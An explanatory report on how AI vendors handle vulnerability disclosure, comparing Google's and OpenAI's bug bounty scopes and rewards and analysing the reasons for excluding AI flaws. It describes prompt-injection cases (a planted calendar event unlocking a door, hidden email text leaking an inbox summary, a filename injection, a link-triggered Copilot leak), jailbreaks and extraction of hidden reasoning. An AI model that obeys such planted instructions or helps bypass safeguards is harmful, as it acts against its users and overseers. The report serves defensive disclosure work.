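Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined which rules companies use. They started from product lists in nine AI categories published by the market research firm Gartner. After grouping the products by company, they had 264 vendors, including model developers and makers of coding assistants and data science platforms. They left out consultancies and companies that only install a chatbot on their website.

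The researchers looked for each vendor's disclosure policy in security.txt files, where websites typically publish security contacts, on three bounty platforms and through web searches. They found documents for 168 vendors and sorted the contents under 15 headings, such as scope, rewards and response times. Only 48 vendors mentioned AI flaws, and the researchers took 422 passages from their policies for closer analysis.

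Two of the researchers independently labelled the same 100 passages by topic. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.816, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that the labels don't depend much on who applied them. One researcher then labelled the remaining passages.

The study found that 96 vendors, or 36%, had no public channel for reporting any flaw. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had a disclosure policy without payment, and 8% offered only a contact address. Only 8% of model providers lacked a channel, compared with 68% of data science platforms. Many AI vendors are young companies, so the missing channels probably reflect immature security more than any opinion about AI.

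The 48 vendors that mentioned AI flaws make up 18% of the sample. The table shows the share of their policies that accepted each of six kinds of flaw. The shares come from the paper's table of counts because its text gives conflicting percentages for harmful output and hallucination.

| Kind of flaw | Mentions in policies | In scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 9 | 100% |
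| Model extraction (stealing a model or its design) | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 7 | 1 | 14% |

These counts are so small that if one more of the seven policies accepted hallucinations, the share would double to 29%. The percentages also leave out every vendor that doesn't mention the flaw, so the ten policies that accept prompt injection make up less than 4% of the whole sample.

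The same pattern appears across all 140 mentions in the study. Policies accepted 29 of 32 flaws (91%) that they described by the security goal at stake, such as access to another customer's data. They accepted 40 of 58 (69%) that they described as attacks on a model, and 25 of 50 (50%) that concerned features such as the content a model generates. This fits the view that what counts as a bug depends on security goals.

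But some of the pattern comes from how the policies are worded. One company might list Brackwater's white-text email as unauthorised data access, while another lists it as prompt injection. Companies want to stop damage, so it would be surprising if a policy that names the damage put it out of scope, whereas a policy that names a technique has to cover harmless uses as well as damaging ones.

### Three profiles

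Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three profiles. They called 46 proactive because these companies explained how to report AI flaws. Nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encouraged such reports and explained their rules in detail. Another 29, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, mostly added AI products or types of flaw to their existing lists. The remaining eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, sent AI reports to a separate channel that paid nothing.

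The silent profile covers 115 vendors whose policies didn't address AI. For 49 of them, the bounty platform that hosted the policy had added AI categories to its submission form, so a researcher could file a report without knowing whether the vendor would accept it. Vendors with silent policies may still fix AI flaws. The code editor Cursor's policy didn't mention them, but the company had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through its agent.

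The study called the other 103 vendors restrictive, which is misleading for most of them because 96 had no reporting channel. Only seven explicitly refused AI reports. Tripadvisor, for example, declared attacks on its AI systems ineligible, and the Brazilian bank Nubank "temporarily" excluded reports on its language model applications.

Piao and colleagues suggest that most vendors think AI flaws fit existing policies, because 82% (216 companies) have no AI-specific rules. This is weak evidence, since 96 of those companies have no policy that could cover an AI flaw, and some of the others may never have considered the question.

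### Rewards and changes in policy

Only 33 bounties published what they paid for AI flaws. Twenty used the same price scale as for other flaws, four paid less for AI flaws, and nine paid more than for most traditional flaws of similar severity. The top reward for an AI flaw never exceeded the top reward for a traditional one. So companies that pay for AI flaws mostly don't pay less for them than for other flaws, but these 33 had already decided that AI flaws were worth paying for.

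The researchers also used archived web pages and platform changelogs to trace 205 AI-related changes at 46 vendors. The earliest was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product. The next was in 2020, when Asana, which makes project management software, accepted prompt injection. That date looks doubtful because the paper gives the month as both March and June, and also reports that people began to discuss prompt injection widely only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

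Three vendors changed their rules in 2021 and 2022, seven in 2023 and at least twenty in 2024. More than fifteen did so in 2025 by August, seven of them for the first time. About 38% of the changes concerned what was in scope, and 19% concerned what was out of scope. Microsoft made the most changes, mainly to how it graded and priced reports. Companies seem to have been working out their rules as they went along, and Nubank's use of the word "temporarily" is consistent with that.

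### Comparison with incidents and research

Piao and colleagues compared these policies with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. They linked 320 incidents from 2011 to 2024 to vendors in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of these incidents and misinformation 15%, but only about 5% of vendors accepted reports on content safety. Another 29% of incidents involved security attacks or models that lacked capability or robustness, and 11% involved breaches of privacy.

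The mismatch is probably real, but these figures may exaggerate it. The database relies heavily on news reports and public submissions, so it is more likely to include a chatbot's racist answer than a data leak that a company quietly repairs. The figures also don't show that a bounty would have prevented the incidents. A developer has little reason to pay someone to find a chatbot's false claim about a politician if a newspaper has already published it.

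Academic research resembled the policies much more closely. The study examined 260 papers on AI attacks from four security conferences between 2020 and 2024, and more than half dealt with technical attacks on models, such as extraction or poisoned training data. This is partly because the papers came from security conferences, which favour the kind of flaw that security bounties have always covered. Papers on bias often appear elsewhere.

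Researchers generally published attacks before vendors wrote rules about them. The first academic paper on model extraction appeared in 2016, but Google and Microsoft were the first vendors to put it explicitly in scope, in 2023. Their security teams could have accepted reports under general rules or worked on the problem internally before then, so the seven-year gap doesn't prove that they ignored it.

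### What public policies leave out

Ten of the vendors ran private bounties, whose rules are visible only to invited researchers. A company that says nothing publicly about AI bugs may therefore still be paying researchers for jailbreaks. The study also had no access to companies' internal testing, and it didn't measure how many AI reports each company received, rejected or fixed. A slow or hostile review team could make a generous policy worse for researchers than a vague one with a helpful team.

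Piao and colleagues revised their paper in January 2026, but its record of policy changes stops in August 2025. At that time, OpenAI paid nothing for AI reports sent through its separate channel, but the safety bounty it opened in March 2026 pays for some such reports. In October, Microsoft (2026) began assessing reports as "Complete" or "Not Complete" across its bounty programmes. The share of policies that accept prompt injection or harmful output may well be higher now, so the 2025 figures are not a reliable description of late 2026.

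### The reasons for refusing a report

The study's list of vendors' reasons for exclusion is its most useful part for judging individual cases. Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the behaviour was expected, five said the flaw was hard to reproduce, four accepted the risk as low, and two said they couldn't patch the flaw directly. Google also argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session.

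These reasons are all less convincing for an agent than for a chatbot. The arguments about impact and the user's own session weaken the most, because an agent can reach other people's data and money.

#### Expected behaviour

Skyscanner, the travel search company, described some issues as "acceptable behavior from LLM models". Cattell and colleagues use a spam filter to show when it is fair to call an issue acceptable. Every filter misses some spam, so a report of one missed email is of little use. But it is valuable to report a simple method that gets any email past the filter, even though each resulting miss looks like any other.

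The invented tenancy clause can fall on either side of this line. If the assistant invents a clause once in a thousand drafts, Brackwater should expect it and have clerks check the drafts. But inventing a right to leave early whenever a tenant mentions moving abroad is a specific fault that Brackwater can test for and correct.

A company can expect the model in an agent to make mistakes without having to accept the consequences. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes an attack on a coding assistant through a file's name. The vendor didn't consider this a security issue because it thought Workspace Trust, a feature that asks programmers whether they trust a folder, should deal with the problem. That is reasonable if the programmer understood the choice. But programmers often open other people's code to inspect it, and few would expect a file's name to contain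 instructions that their assistant would follow.

#### No measurable impact

Asana excluded bugs with "no measurable security impact", and Amazon used similar reasoning for hallucinations. If a tenant loses her deposit because she relied on a clause the AI invented, her loss is measurable, but it isn't a security impact because nobody has read, altered or blocked anything they shouldn't have. The exclusion follows from the company's definition of a bug and doesn't show that the flaw is harmless.

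A company has a stronger reason to reject a report when the reporter has bypassed a restriction but can't show any harm from it. Microsoft's Copilot assistant blocked uploads of certain file types, and a researcher got around this by encoding a file as text in base64. Mynavi News' *AIの脆弱性とは何か、Microsoftとセキュリティ研究者の間で論争に* (2026) reports that Microsoft rejected this along with the researcher's other findings. The company said that reports can fall out of scope when they cross no security boundary, affect only the finder's own environment, or reveal only low-privilege information. Other researchers disagreed about whether the upload trick was a vulnerability or just poor input checking. Microsoft has the better argument unless someone shows that a file uploaded this way can cause harm.

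An error that looks harmless can give an attacker access to a computer when an AI agent acts on it. Suppose a coding model often invents the same name for a software package that doesn't exist. In a chat window, the programmer looks for the package, finds nothing and loses five minutes. But if an agent installs packages by itself, an attacker can register the invented name, publish malware under it and take over the computer when the agent installs it.

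#### Harm only in the user's own session

Google's argument shows that a jailbreak doesn't attack another user, which is a good reason to keep it out of a security bounty. But the harm can still reach people other than the one who typed the prompt. When a user tricks a chatbot into writing a rude poem, he gets what he asked for and nobody else sees it. Instructions for a nerve agent, however, put people at risk who were never in the session.

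Even the security half of the argument can fail with agents, because an attacker working entirely within his own session can still take other customers' data if the agent has access to it. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a test in which a simple prompt injection made an agent leak credit card details and book a trip for $0. Tenable sells security products, so it has a reason to choose dramatic examples, but the point doesn't depend on how common such agents are.

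An attacker can also get into someone else's session. In January 2026, the month of the dispute over rejected reports, Microsoft fixed a flaw called Reprompt in the consumer version of Copilot. According to iTnews' *Microsoft patches single-click Copilot data stealing attack*, the victim only had to click a link that opened Copilot with a prompt already filled in. Copilot then took further instructions from the attacker's server and could send back the victim's location and past conversations. Microsoft's decisions look consistent if the test is whether someone other than the attacker is harmed. That is a better test than whether the flaw stays within one session, because Reprompt did and Microsoft still fixed it.

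#### Not reproducible

Meta excluded problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced". A model can give different answers to the same input, so a reporter may see a failure that the company's reviewers cannot repeat. The exclusion is fair for a chatbot that insulted a tenant once, because engineers can't confirm that they have fixed a fault they have never seen.

An attacker doesn't need consistency if he can keep trying. Suppose the white-text email fools Brackwater's assistant with probability *p* each time, and that attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

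1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an attack works 5% of the time, a reviewer who tries it five times has a 77% chance of seeing it fail every time and may close the report. An attacker who sends 50 emails has a 92% chance of getting the bank details at least once. Real attempts aren't fully independent, and someone may notice the repeated emails, so the attacker's true chance could be lower.

A required success rate, such as the 50% in OpenAI's safety bounty, is easier to apply than "consistently", but it would still exclude this attack. A better rule for agents would also consider how easily an attacker can try again and how much damage one success does. A 5% chance of sending a landlord's bank details to a thief matters much more than a 5% chance of a rude reply.

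#### Cannot be patched

OpenAI excludes model behaviour partly because engineers can't fix it directly, and Google said that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. Both reasons are plausible for the model itself. A company that paid a bounty for every variation on the nerve-agent play could spend a great deal without making the model much safer.

But companies regularly repair the systems around their models. Microsoft first tried to fix EchoLeak, a Copilot flaw found by the security company Aim, in April 2025 and discovered further problems in May, according to Fortune (2025). Aim didn't publish its research until Microsoft had fully fixed the flaw. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that Microsoft also made a fix on its own servers for CoSnitch, a later chain of flaws that let Copilot leak sensitive data. Even data leaks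 in Copilot aren't always listed in the CVE catalogue. CoSnitch received a CVE number, but Reprompt, another Copilot data leak, did not.

Agents offer more places to make such repairs. Brackwater can't guarantee that Claude will never follow a hidden instruction, but it can block the assistant from sending bank details to an address not already on file, or require a clerk to approve every message that contains an account number. These limits work even when the model tries to follow a hidden instruction, and Brackwater needs reports of successful attacks to know where to put them.

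## What the public bug bounties pay for

Google and OpenAI both pay outsiders who find attacks like these in their products. Both cover the main case, in which a stranger gets someone's AI assistant to act against her, but they set different rewards for it. OpenAI will also pay for reports of a model revealing its hidden reasoning, but Google probably won't.

### Google's first criteria

Google first covered AI in its abuse bounty, which it ran alongside its bounty for security flaws. A version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* from before October 2025 defines an abuse risk as a feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. For example, a social network may let people upload their contacts to see which friends have joined. If it doesn't limit these lookups, a spammer can use them to build a huge list of real users. Nobody has broken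 in, and the company wants to keep the feature, so the fix is to limit how often people can use it.

Google's abuse bounty pays for reports of abuse methods, not individual cases. A researcher who shows how to get many fake reviews past the checks on Google Maps qualifies, but one who reports a restaurant with suspicious ratings doesn't.

In 2023 Google published criteria for bug reports about AI. A prompt injection qualified if the victim couldn't see it and it changed the victim's account or property. It also qualified in any tool whose answers help make decisions about other people. For example, if Google had sold a tool for ranking rental applicants, a hidden line in an application that moved the applicant to the top would have qualified. Extracting a system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation starts, qualified only if the prompt contained something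 sensitive. Jailbreaks and false answers in the user's own session didn't qualify.

Attacks on the model itself had to meet similar conditions. Getting a model to repeat its training data counted if the data was private, such as someone's phone number, but not if it was the first page of a published novel. Tampering with the training data counted only if the model's output then changed a victim's account or data. Making a model misclassify an input counted if it reliably defeated a security control, for example by getting malware past a scanner, but not if the model only mistook a photograph of a cat for a toaster.

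To earn a bounty for model theft, a researcher had to extract the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model. Distillation produces only an imitation, so a researcher who copied much of a Google model's ability by asking it a million questions would have earned nothing under this rule, even though Google forbids distillation.

Google also excluded harm that people could already do with other tools, and harmful answers that were already online. This is sensible, since paying for reports of freely available facts would make nobody safer. But the rule is hard to apply when a model combines facts from many obscure pages into one usable set of instructions.

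Google judged how much damage an attack could do and how likely it was, then multiplied the two to set the reward. An attack that scored high on both could earn up to $13,337, while one that scored low on both earned only a public credit. The damage score took into account how many users were at risk. Google considered an attack less likely if, for example, the attacker first needed access to the victim's phone.

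In the first year of its AI bug bounties, Google received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products and paid more than $50,000, according to its *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. About one report in six led a product team to reduce the problem, a rate similar to that of Google's other bounties. This is some evidence that AI reports were no more likely than others to waste reviewers' time.

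### Google's AI programme of October 2025

On October 6, 2025, Google moved AI reports into a separate bounty, the AI Vulnerability Reward Program. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explained in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that the program puts security and abuse under a single set of rules and reward tables. One panel reviews every report and pays the highest reward available in either category, so researchers no longer have to guess which kind of flaw they have found.

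Google's AI bug bounty covers flaws in which interaction with a language model or another generative AI system is integral, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. That includes a planted email that misleads Gemini, Google's AI assistant, but not a faulty password form on Gemini's login page, which Google's ordinary security bounty might cover.

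Google pays most for what it calls rogue actions, in which an attack changes a victim's account or data. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that these earn up to $20,000 in flagship products, which include Search, the Gemini apps and core Workspace applications such as Gmail and Calendar. They earn up to $15,000 in standard products, such as the coding agent Jules. Leaks of sensitive data earn up to $15,000 in both groups and up to $10,000 in Google's remaining AI products.

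The highest base reward in Google's AI bug bounty is $20,000. Bonuses can raise a single reward to $30,000, which some coverage gave as the base reward. Google applies the same multipliers as in its other bounties.

The programme also pays smaller rewards for several other flaws. One is persistent manipulation of a victim's AI environment, such as planting a false instruction in her assistant's memory that affects every later conversation. Phishing through a Google page qualifies if an attacker can insert lasting content that other users see without a warning that a user wrote it. Stealing a model's parameters, switching on features without authorisation and causing a lasting outage also qualify. Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000* lists a maximum reward of $5,000 each for phishing, model theft and manipulation of the assistant's context.

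### Why Google leaves out content

SecurityWeek reports that Google's AI bug bounty excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues. An alignment issue is model behavior the developer didn't intend, such as flattering a user who is plainly wrong. The exclusion of prompt injection looks odd because one of Google's own examples of what it wants reported is a planted prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to 30K*.

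The two positions are consistent if prompt injection is only a method. Google pays when a prompt, usually one planted by a third party, affects a victim, but not when someone types a prompt and merely gets a strange answer. Piao, Li and Woods found the same pattern across the industry.

Google gives two reasons for excluding content problems from its bounty. It says a bounty is meant to bring in reports of security flaws and abuse quickly, and isn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues". It also wants people to report bad answers with the product's feedback button. Kotsovinos and Flynn say the button records details the safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model, such as the model version and the user's context.

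The second reason is a good one for using the button, because a pasted answer without the model version may be impossible to investigate, especially after Google has updated the model. But it doesn't explain why Google shouldn't pay for these reports, since Google could collect the same details through the button and still reward the best ones. The decision not to pay has to rest on the first reason and on the difficulty of repairing a model one answer at a time.

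### OpenAI's security bounty

OpenAI opened its security bounty in April 2023 with rewards from $200 for minor flaws to $20,000 for exceptional ones, according to ITPro's *OpenAI to pay up to $20k in rewards through new bug bounty*. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) announced changes to its bounties, and SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities* reports that the maximum rose to $100,000.

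Actual rewards could be low despite a high maximum. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* describes OpenAI's rewards as fairly low compared with its competitors'. It cites Parameter Labs, whose experts received only $5,000 for a flaw that let them read private chats.

On November 2, 2026, OpenAI raised its prices. The midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, as Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports. The headline figure of $172,000 combines an exceptional reward with every available bonus, so most researchers should look at the smaller numbers:

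- A critical flaw in a core product, such as ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex or the API, has a base reward of up to $30,000.
- An exceptional critical flaw has a base reward of up to $100,000, the same as before.
- Bonuses multiply the base. They depend on the quality of the report, the researcher's record with the programme and whether the flaw is in a feature that OpenAI wants people to test.

Punto Informatico gives a multiplier of 1.30 for a recent feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report. The final total implies another 1.15 for a researcher at the loyalty level OpenAI calls 31337:

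$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI presented this sum as an illustration and had not paid it to anyone. In another of OpenAI's examples, the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577. Dividing the higher figure by the same three multipliers gives almost exactly $30,000, so the example seems to combine the full base reward with every bonus. A newcomer who found the same flaw in an old feature and wrote an excellent report could expect about $34,500 if beginners get no loyalty bonus.

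For an ordinary critical flaw, the larger base reward raises the payment much more than the bonuses do. In the account example, the base rose by a factor of about 4.6, while all three bonuses together add 72%. Because of the loyalty bonus, two people can earn different amounts for the same flaw. An account takeover is equally dangerous whoever reports it, but OpenAI may find the loyalty bonus worthwhile if it keeps skilled researchers from moving to other companies' bounties.

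OpenAI applied the new ranges to reports it had not yet rewarded. It also promised to pay the difference on rewards from the previous 30 days. Without that promise, a researcher who reported a serious flaw in October would have been paid less than if they had waited until November.

### OpenAI's safety bounty

OpenAI's security bounty has never paid for reports about a model's behaviour. In March 2026 the company opened the Safety Bug Bounty to cover some of these reports, in three named areas.

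Most of the detail in OpenAI's bounty rules concerns agents. OpenAI pays for reports of attacks in which an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent at least half the time and makes it do something harmful or leak the victim's sensitive information. It also pays for reports that one of its own agents performs a forbidden action on OpenAI's website at scale, such as opening thousands of accounts. Other harmful actions can qualify if the researcher shows that the harm is plausible and material. This category includes attacks through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting a model to other programs, such as a calendar. Researchers who test these connections must also follow the other programs' terms.

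The proprietary information area covers model answers that reveal information related to the model's hidden reasoning, and flaws that expose OpenAI's other secrets.

Under account and platform integrity, researchers can report ways to get past OpenAI's controls against automated use, make a suspicious account look trustworthy, or return after a ban. A company that copies a model's answers through thousands of accounts needs such methods, so the bounty also helps OpenAI enforce its limits on distillation. If a flaw lets someone use data or features beyond their permissions, OpenAI wants it reported to the security bounty instead.

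A report in any area must describe a design or implementation issue in an active product that an attacker could abuse to cause material harm, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. There must also be a clear set of steps that would address the issue. Under OpenAI's rules, the programme rewards bug fixes and "cannot reward requests for general product improvements".

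Suppose a researcher finds that an OpenAI agent will send files to any address it reads on a web page. Recommending that the agent ask the user before sending a file to a new address gives engineers something specific to build, while recommending that it be more careful does not. Requiring a specific recommendation is reasonable for a company that wants to repair its products quickly. It also favours reports of flaws in the software around the model, since few outsiders could name the exact training change that would stop a model from obeying hidden text.

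The maximum reward is $7,500, as Quinn reports. The November increase was for the security bounty, and it quadrupled the highest base reward for a critical flaw.

### Scope and prices

The table sets the two companies' bounties side by side. The top rewards are ceilings, and the companies decide what each report earns.

| Bounty and date | Main flaws in scope | Main exclusions | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
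| Google's abuse bounty, AI criteria of 2023 | Hidden injections that change a victim's account, leaks of private training data, exact model theft | Jailbreaks and false answers in the user's own session | $13,337 |
| Google's AI bounty, October 2025 | Rogue actions, data leaks, phishing, model theft, lasting manipulation of a victim's assistant | Jailbreaks, alignment issues and injections that affect only content | $20,000 base, $30,000 with bonuses |
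| OpenAI's security bounty, opened April 2023, prices of November 2026 | Technical flaws in OpenAI's products and systems | Model behaviour | $30,000 base for a critical flaw, $100,000 base for an exceptional one, $171,925 with all bonuses |
| OpenAI's safety bounty, March 2026 | Hijacked agents, leaked reasoning, ways around bans and account checks | Jailbreaks and general product improvements | $7,500 |

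A researcher's location can also affect whether she gets paid. Under its older abuse rules, Google cannot reward people on sanctions lists or in sanctioned territories, including Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Crimea. It had also stopped paying people in Russia because of what it called administrative difficulties. China was not among the named examples, so a researcher in Shanghai might have earned money from Google for reporting a flaw, while Anthropic would refuse her as a customer.

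### Five reports under both sets of rules

Suppose Brackwater's engineer tests assistants from Google and OpenAI in her spare time, using only her own accounts and devices. She finds five problems, each of which affects both companies' assistants. The table gives the likely verdicts, with rewards before any bonus.

| Report | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Text planted in a calendar event opens a smart lock | In scope, up to $20,000 | In scope if it works at least half the time, up to $7,500 |
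| A summary of private emails reaches an attacker | In scope, up to $15,000 | In scope if it works at least half the time, up to $7,500 |
| A user gets the model to write rude text | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| A user gets dangerous technical help in his own session | Out of scope | Out of scope on the most natural reading |
| The model reveals its hidden reasoning | Probably out of scope | In scope, up to $7,500 |

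#### The smart lock

An attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with an instruction in its description. When she asks her assistant what is on her calendar today, it reads the invitation, follows the instruction and unlocks her front door.

Google counts this as a rogue action, and it is almost identical to the company's own example. OODA Loop also mentions an earlier attack in which a poisoned Google Calendar event could open smart shutters and turn off the lights. The $20,000 maximum applies if the flaw is in a flagship product, such as the Gemini app. If Google placed the vulnerable feature in its standard group, the maximum would fall to $15,000.

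OpenAI's bug bounty covers attacks in which a third party's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful. Opening a stranger's door is clearly harmful, so the attack could qualify even if another company makes the lock. The engineer would have to show that the attack works at least half the time and suggest a specific fix, such as making the agent ask for confirmation before it unlocks anything.

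#### The email summary

In one example Google gives of a data leak it wants reported, text planted by an attacker tells the assistant to summarise the victim's inbox and send the attacker the summary. Google pays up to $15,000 for such a leak if the flaw is in a flagship or standard product. The leak must happen without the victim's approval, so the report is much weaker if the assistant first shows her the attacker's address and asks whether to send the message, and she clicks yes. It might still qualify if the assistant described the message misleadingly, because her click would then hardly count as approval.

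OpenAI's rule on hijacked agents covers leaks of sensitive information as well as harmful actions, so the result is the same as for the lock. If the attacker instead changed a number in a web request and OpenAI's server returned someone else's summary, that would be a failure of access control. It would go to the security bounty, where a critical flaw can earn a base of $30,000. Punto Informatico gives a flaw that exposes users' messages as an example of an exceptional finding. Both flaws expose the same emails, but the maximum reward is at least four times as high when the fault is in conventional software.

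One argument for this difference is that a flaw in a server may expose every customer at once, while a planted email has to reach each victim and fool her agent. But an attacker can send a planted email to a million people, and then the two flaws may do similar damage. OpenAI's teams can move a report from one bounty to the other, so the engineer wouldn't lose the higher reward by choosing the wrong form.

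#### The rude text

If a user gets a model to write a poem insulting his landlord, neither Google nor OpenAI will pay a bounty for it. Google treats this as a content issue to report through the feedback button, and OpenAI's rules list rude language as an example of a jailbreak that doesn't qualify.

The verdict could change if the text appeared in someone else's session. If an attacker planted an instruction in a tenant's assistant that made it insult her every day, Google could treat this as lasting manipulation of her AI environment, for which it pays up to about $5,000. OpenAI would ask whether the harm was material. An unpleasant poem probably wouldn't qualify, but a report would be much stronger if it showed that the same technique could make the assistant give her a false bank account for the rent.

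#### The dangerous technical help

This user asks for help with a nerve agent and gets past the model's refusals. The possible harm is far worse than that of a rude poem, but Google's rules lead to the same verdict because the programme excludes all jailbreaks, however dangerous the answer. Under the 2023 criteria, the engineer would have failed because the answer appeared in the user's own session.

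OpenAI's text is harder to interpret. It puts jailbreaks out of scope for the public programme, but it also excludes "general content-policy bypasses without demonstrable safety or abuse impact". A reader could infer that a bypass with a demonstrable impact is in scope. The examples support that reading, since rude language and facts that anyone can find through a search engine are both harmless. OpenAI also promises to consider other flaws case by case if they create a direct path to user harm and have a discrete fix.

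The engineer probably still wouldn't receive a bounty. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks, with no exception for dangerous ones, and directs researchers to occasional private campaigns on particular harms. She would also struggle to name a discrete fix. The clause on individual cases lets OpenAI pay her, but she couldn't rely on that before starting the work.

#### The hidden reasoning

In the last case, the engineer gets the model to print the intermediate reasoning that it normally hides. OpenAI's rules explicitly cover this. She doesn't need to show that anyone was hurt, because the category is about OpenAI's own information. The extraction campaign of July 2026 shows why such reports are useful to the company.

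Google has no category for revealing a model's hidden reasoning. The nearest is model theft, but the reasoning is text that the model writes, and the engineer has not taken any parameters. The 2023 criteria had a closer match, a rule on extracting the model's initial instructions, but Google paid under it only when the instructions contained sensitive information. If the hidden reasoning included another customer's data, it would count as a data leak, which Google pays for. Otherwise she has only seen hidden reasoning from her own session, and Google's published categories offer no clear reward for that.

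### Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta

Anthropic's public security bounty wouldn't pay for the rude text or the dangerous help, since both are jailbreaks. Microsoft would probably reject the rude text too, because it affects only the finder's own environment. The email summary should pass that test because it goes from the victim to the attacker. Meta requires consistent reproduction, so it could reject the smart-lock report if the attack works only sometimes. The requirement doesn't specify what percentage of attempts must succeed, so the researcher can't know when to stop testing and submit.

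### What Google has paid

Google had paid more than $430,000 for AI flaws by the time it launched the AI programme. In all of 2025 it paid $890,000 for them, including $390,000 through the new programme, according to heise's *Google*. The $890,000 was about 5% of the $17.1 million Google paid across all its bounties that year.

One event in Tokyo produced 70 valid AI reports and $400,000 in rewards, nearly half of Google's annual figure if that figure includes the event. The published maximum rewards are only a rough guide to how researchers earn money from AI flaws, because a few days of organised testing can pay almost as much as months of ordinary submissions.

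The Tokyo reports earned an average of about $5,700 each. At a cloud computing event in Sunnyvale, 130 reports earned $1.6 million, or about $12,300 each, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. The difference may reflect how serious the flaws were as much as how Google prices them, but it suggests that a skilled researcher could earn more studying cloud servers than Gemini.

### The flood of automated reports

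Higher rewards attract more reports, and AI has made reports very easy to write, but someone still has to read them. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says the company now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and that the average report is three times as long. According to Clubic, curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, ended its bounty in January 2026 after a rise in unreliable reports, many written with AI.

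Google's bounty for open-source software ran into the same problem. In 2025 it rewarded 62 of the 192 reports it received. Invalid AI-generated submissions then overwhelmed the reviewers, so by October 2026 Google had stopped accepting reports on product vulnerabilities there (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*), even from honest researchers.

Companies can protect their reviewers by asking for proof. Google requires people to verify AI flaws before reporting them and to explain the threat in plain language. OpenAI's 15% quality bonus rewards a reliable demonstration, which shows engineers when the flaw can be exploited and how much damage it does. OpenAI didn't describe the bonus as a response to automated reports, but it should help, since software that invents flaws can't easily produce a working attack. The bonus does less to discourage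 people who send hundreds of weak reports and hope that one succeeds, because they lose almost nothing when a report is rejected.

Google will also automatically disclose reports that are submitted to its general bounty from December 1, 2026 and earn $10,000 or more. It will publish them at least 30 days after the fix, and researchers can remain anonymous and propose edits. Google expects the first disclosures in early 2027 and hopes they will teach both people and AI agents what a good report looks like. It is unclear from the announcement whether rewards from the separate AI programme count. If they do, outsiders will be able to study the rogue actions and data leaks that earned the largest rewards, but not reports in categories with a $5,000 ceiling, which would all fall below the threshold.

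## Paid searches for jailbreaks in dangerous fields

OpenAI and Anthropic exclude jailbreaks from their public bounties but pay tens of thousands of dollars for some of them through separate programmes. OpenAI's private campaigns have covered biological risks in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). Anthropic runs a similar, continuing programme. Both companies reserve the full reward for a universal jailbreak, which must work on a whole list of forbidden questions.

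### Why universal jailbreaks earn a reward

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) counts a jailbreak as universal only if it works reliably on the vast majority of questions in one field and produces highly detailed harmful information. This definition is based on what a novice would need to make a weapon. A novice can't check a chemical procedure himself, so the answers have to be reliable. Making a weapon also takes many steps, so the jailbreak has to work on nearly all of them.

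They illustrate this with a simple model that treats the project as a series of independent steps. It assumes that the attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, which matches the result of their most successful tester. The chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps of a ten-step project is then

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6%. This is probably too low for a determined attacker, who can look up a missing step elsewhere or get by with a partial answer. Still, it explains why a developer would pay much more for a method that works on every question than for one that works on a single question.

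A fixed list of questions also makes success easy to check, because the developer can ask the same questions of a model without safeguards and compare its answers with the ones a researcher extracted. There are no comparable reference answers for rudeness or flattery.

The company can also act on the report, because engineers can retrain a classifier without changing the main model. Anthropic did this in June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Its new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic, but it also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

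### Anthropic's invited test

In August 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of an unreleased safety system. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. The programme covered cybersecurity as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It was invitation-only, but experienced researchers could apply.

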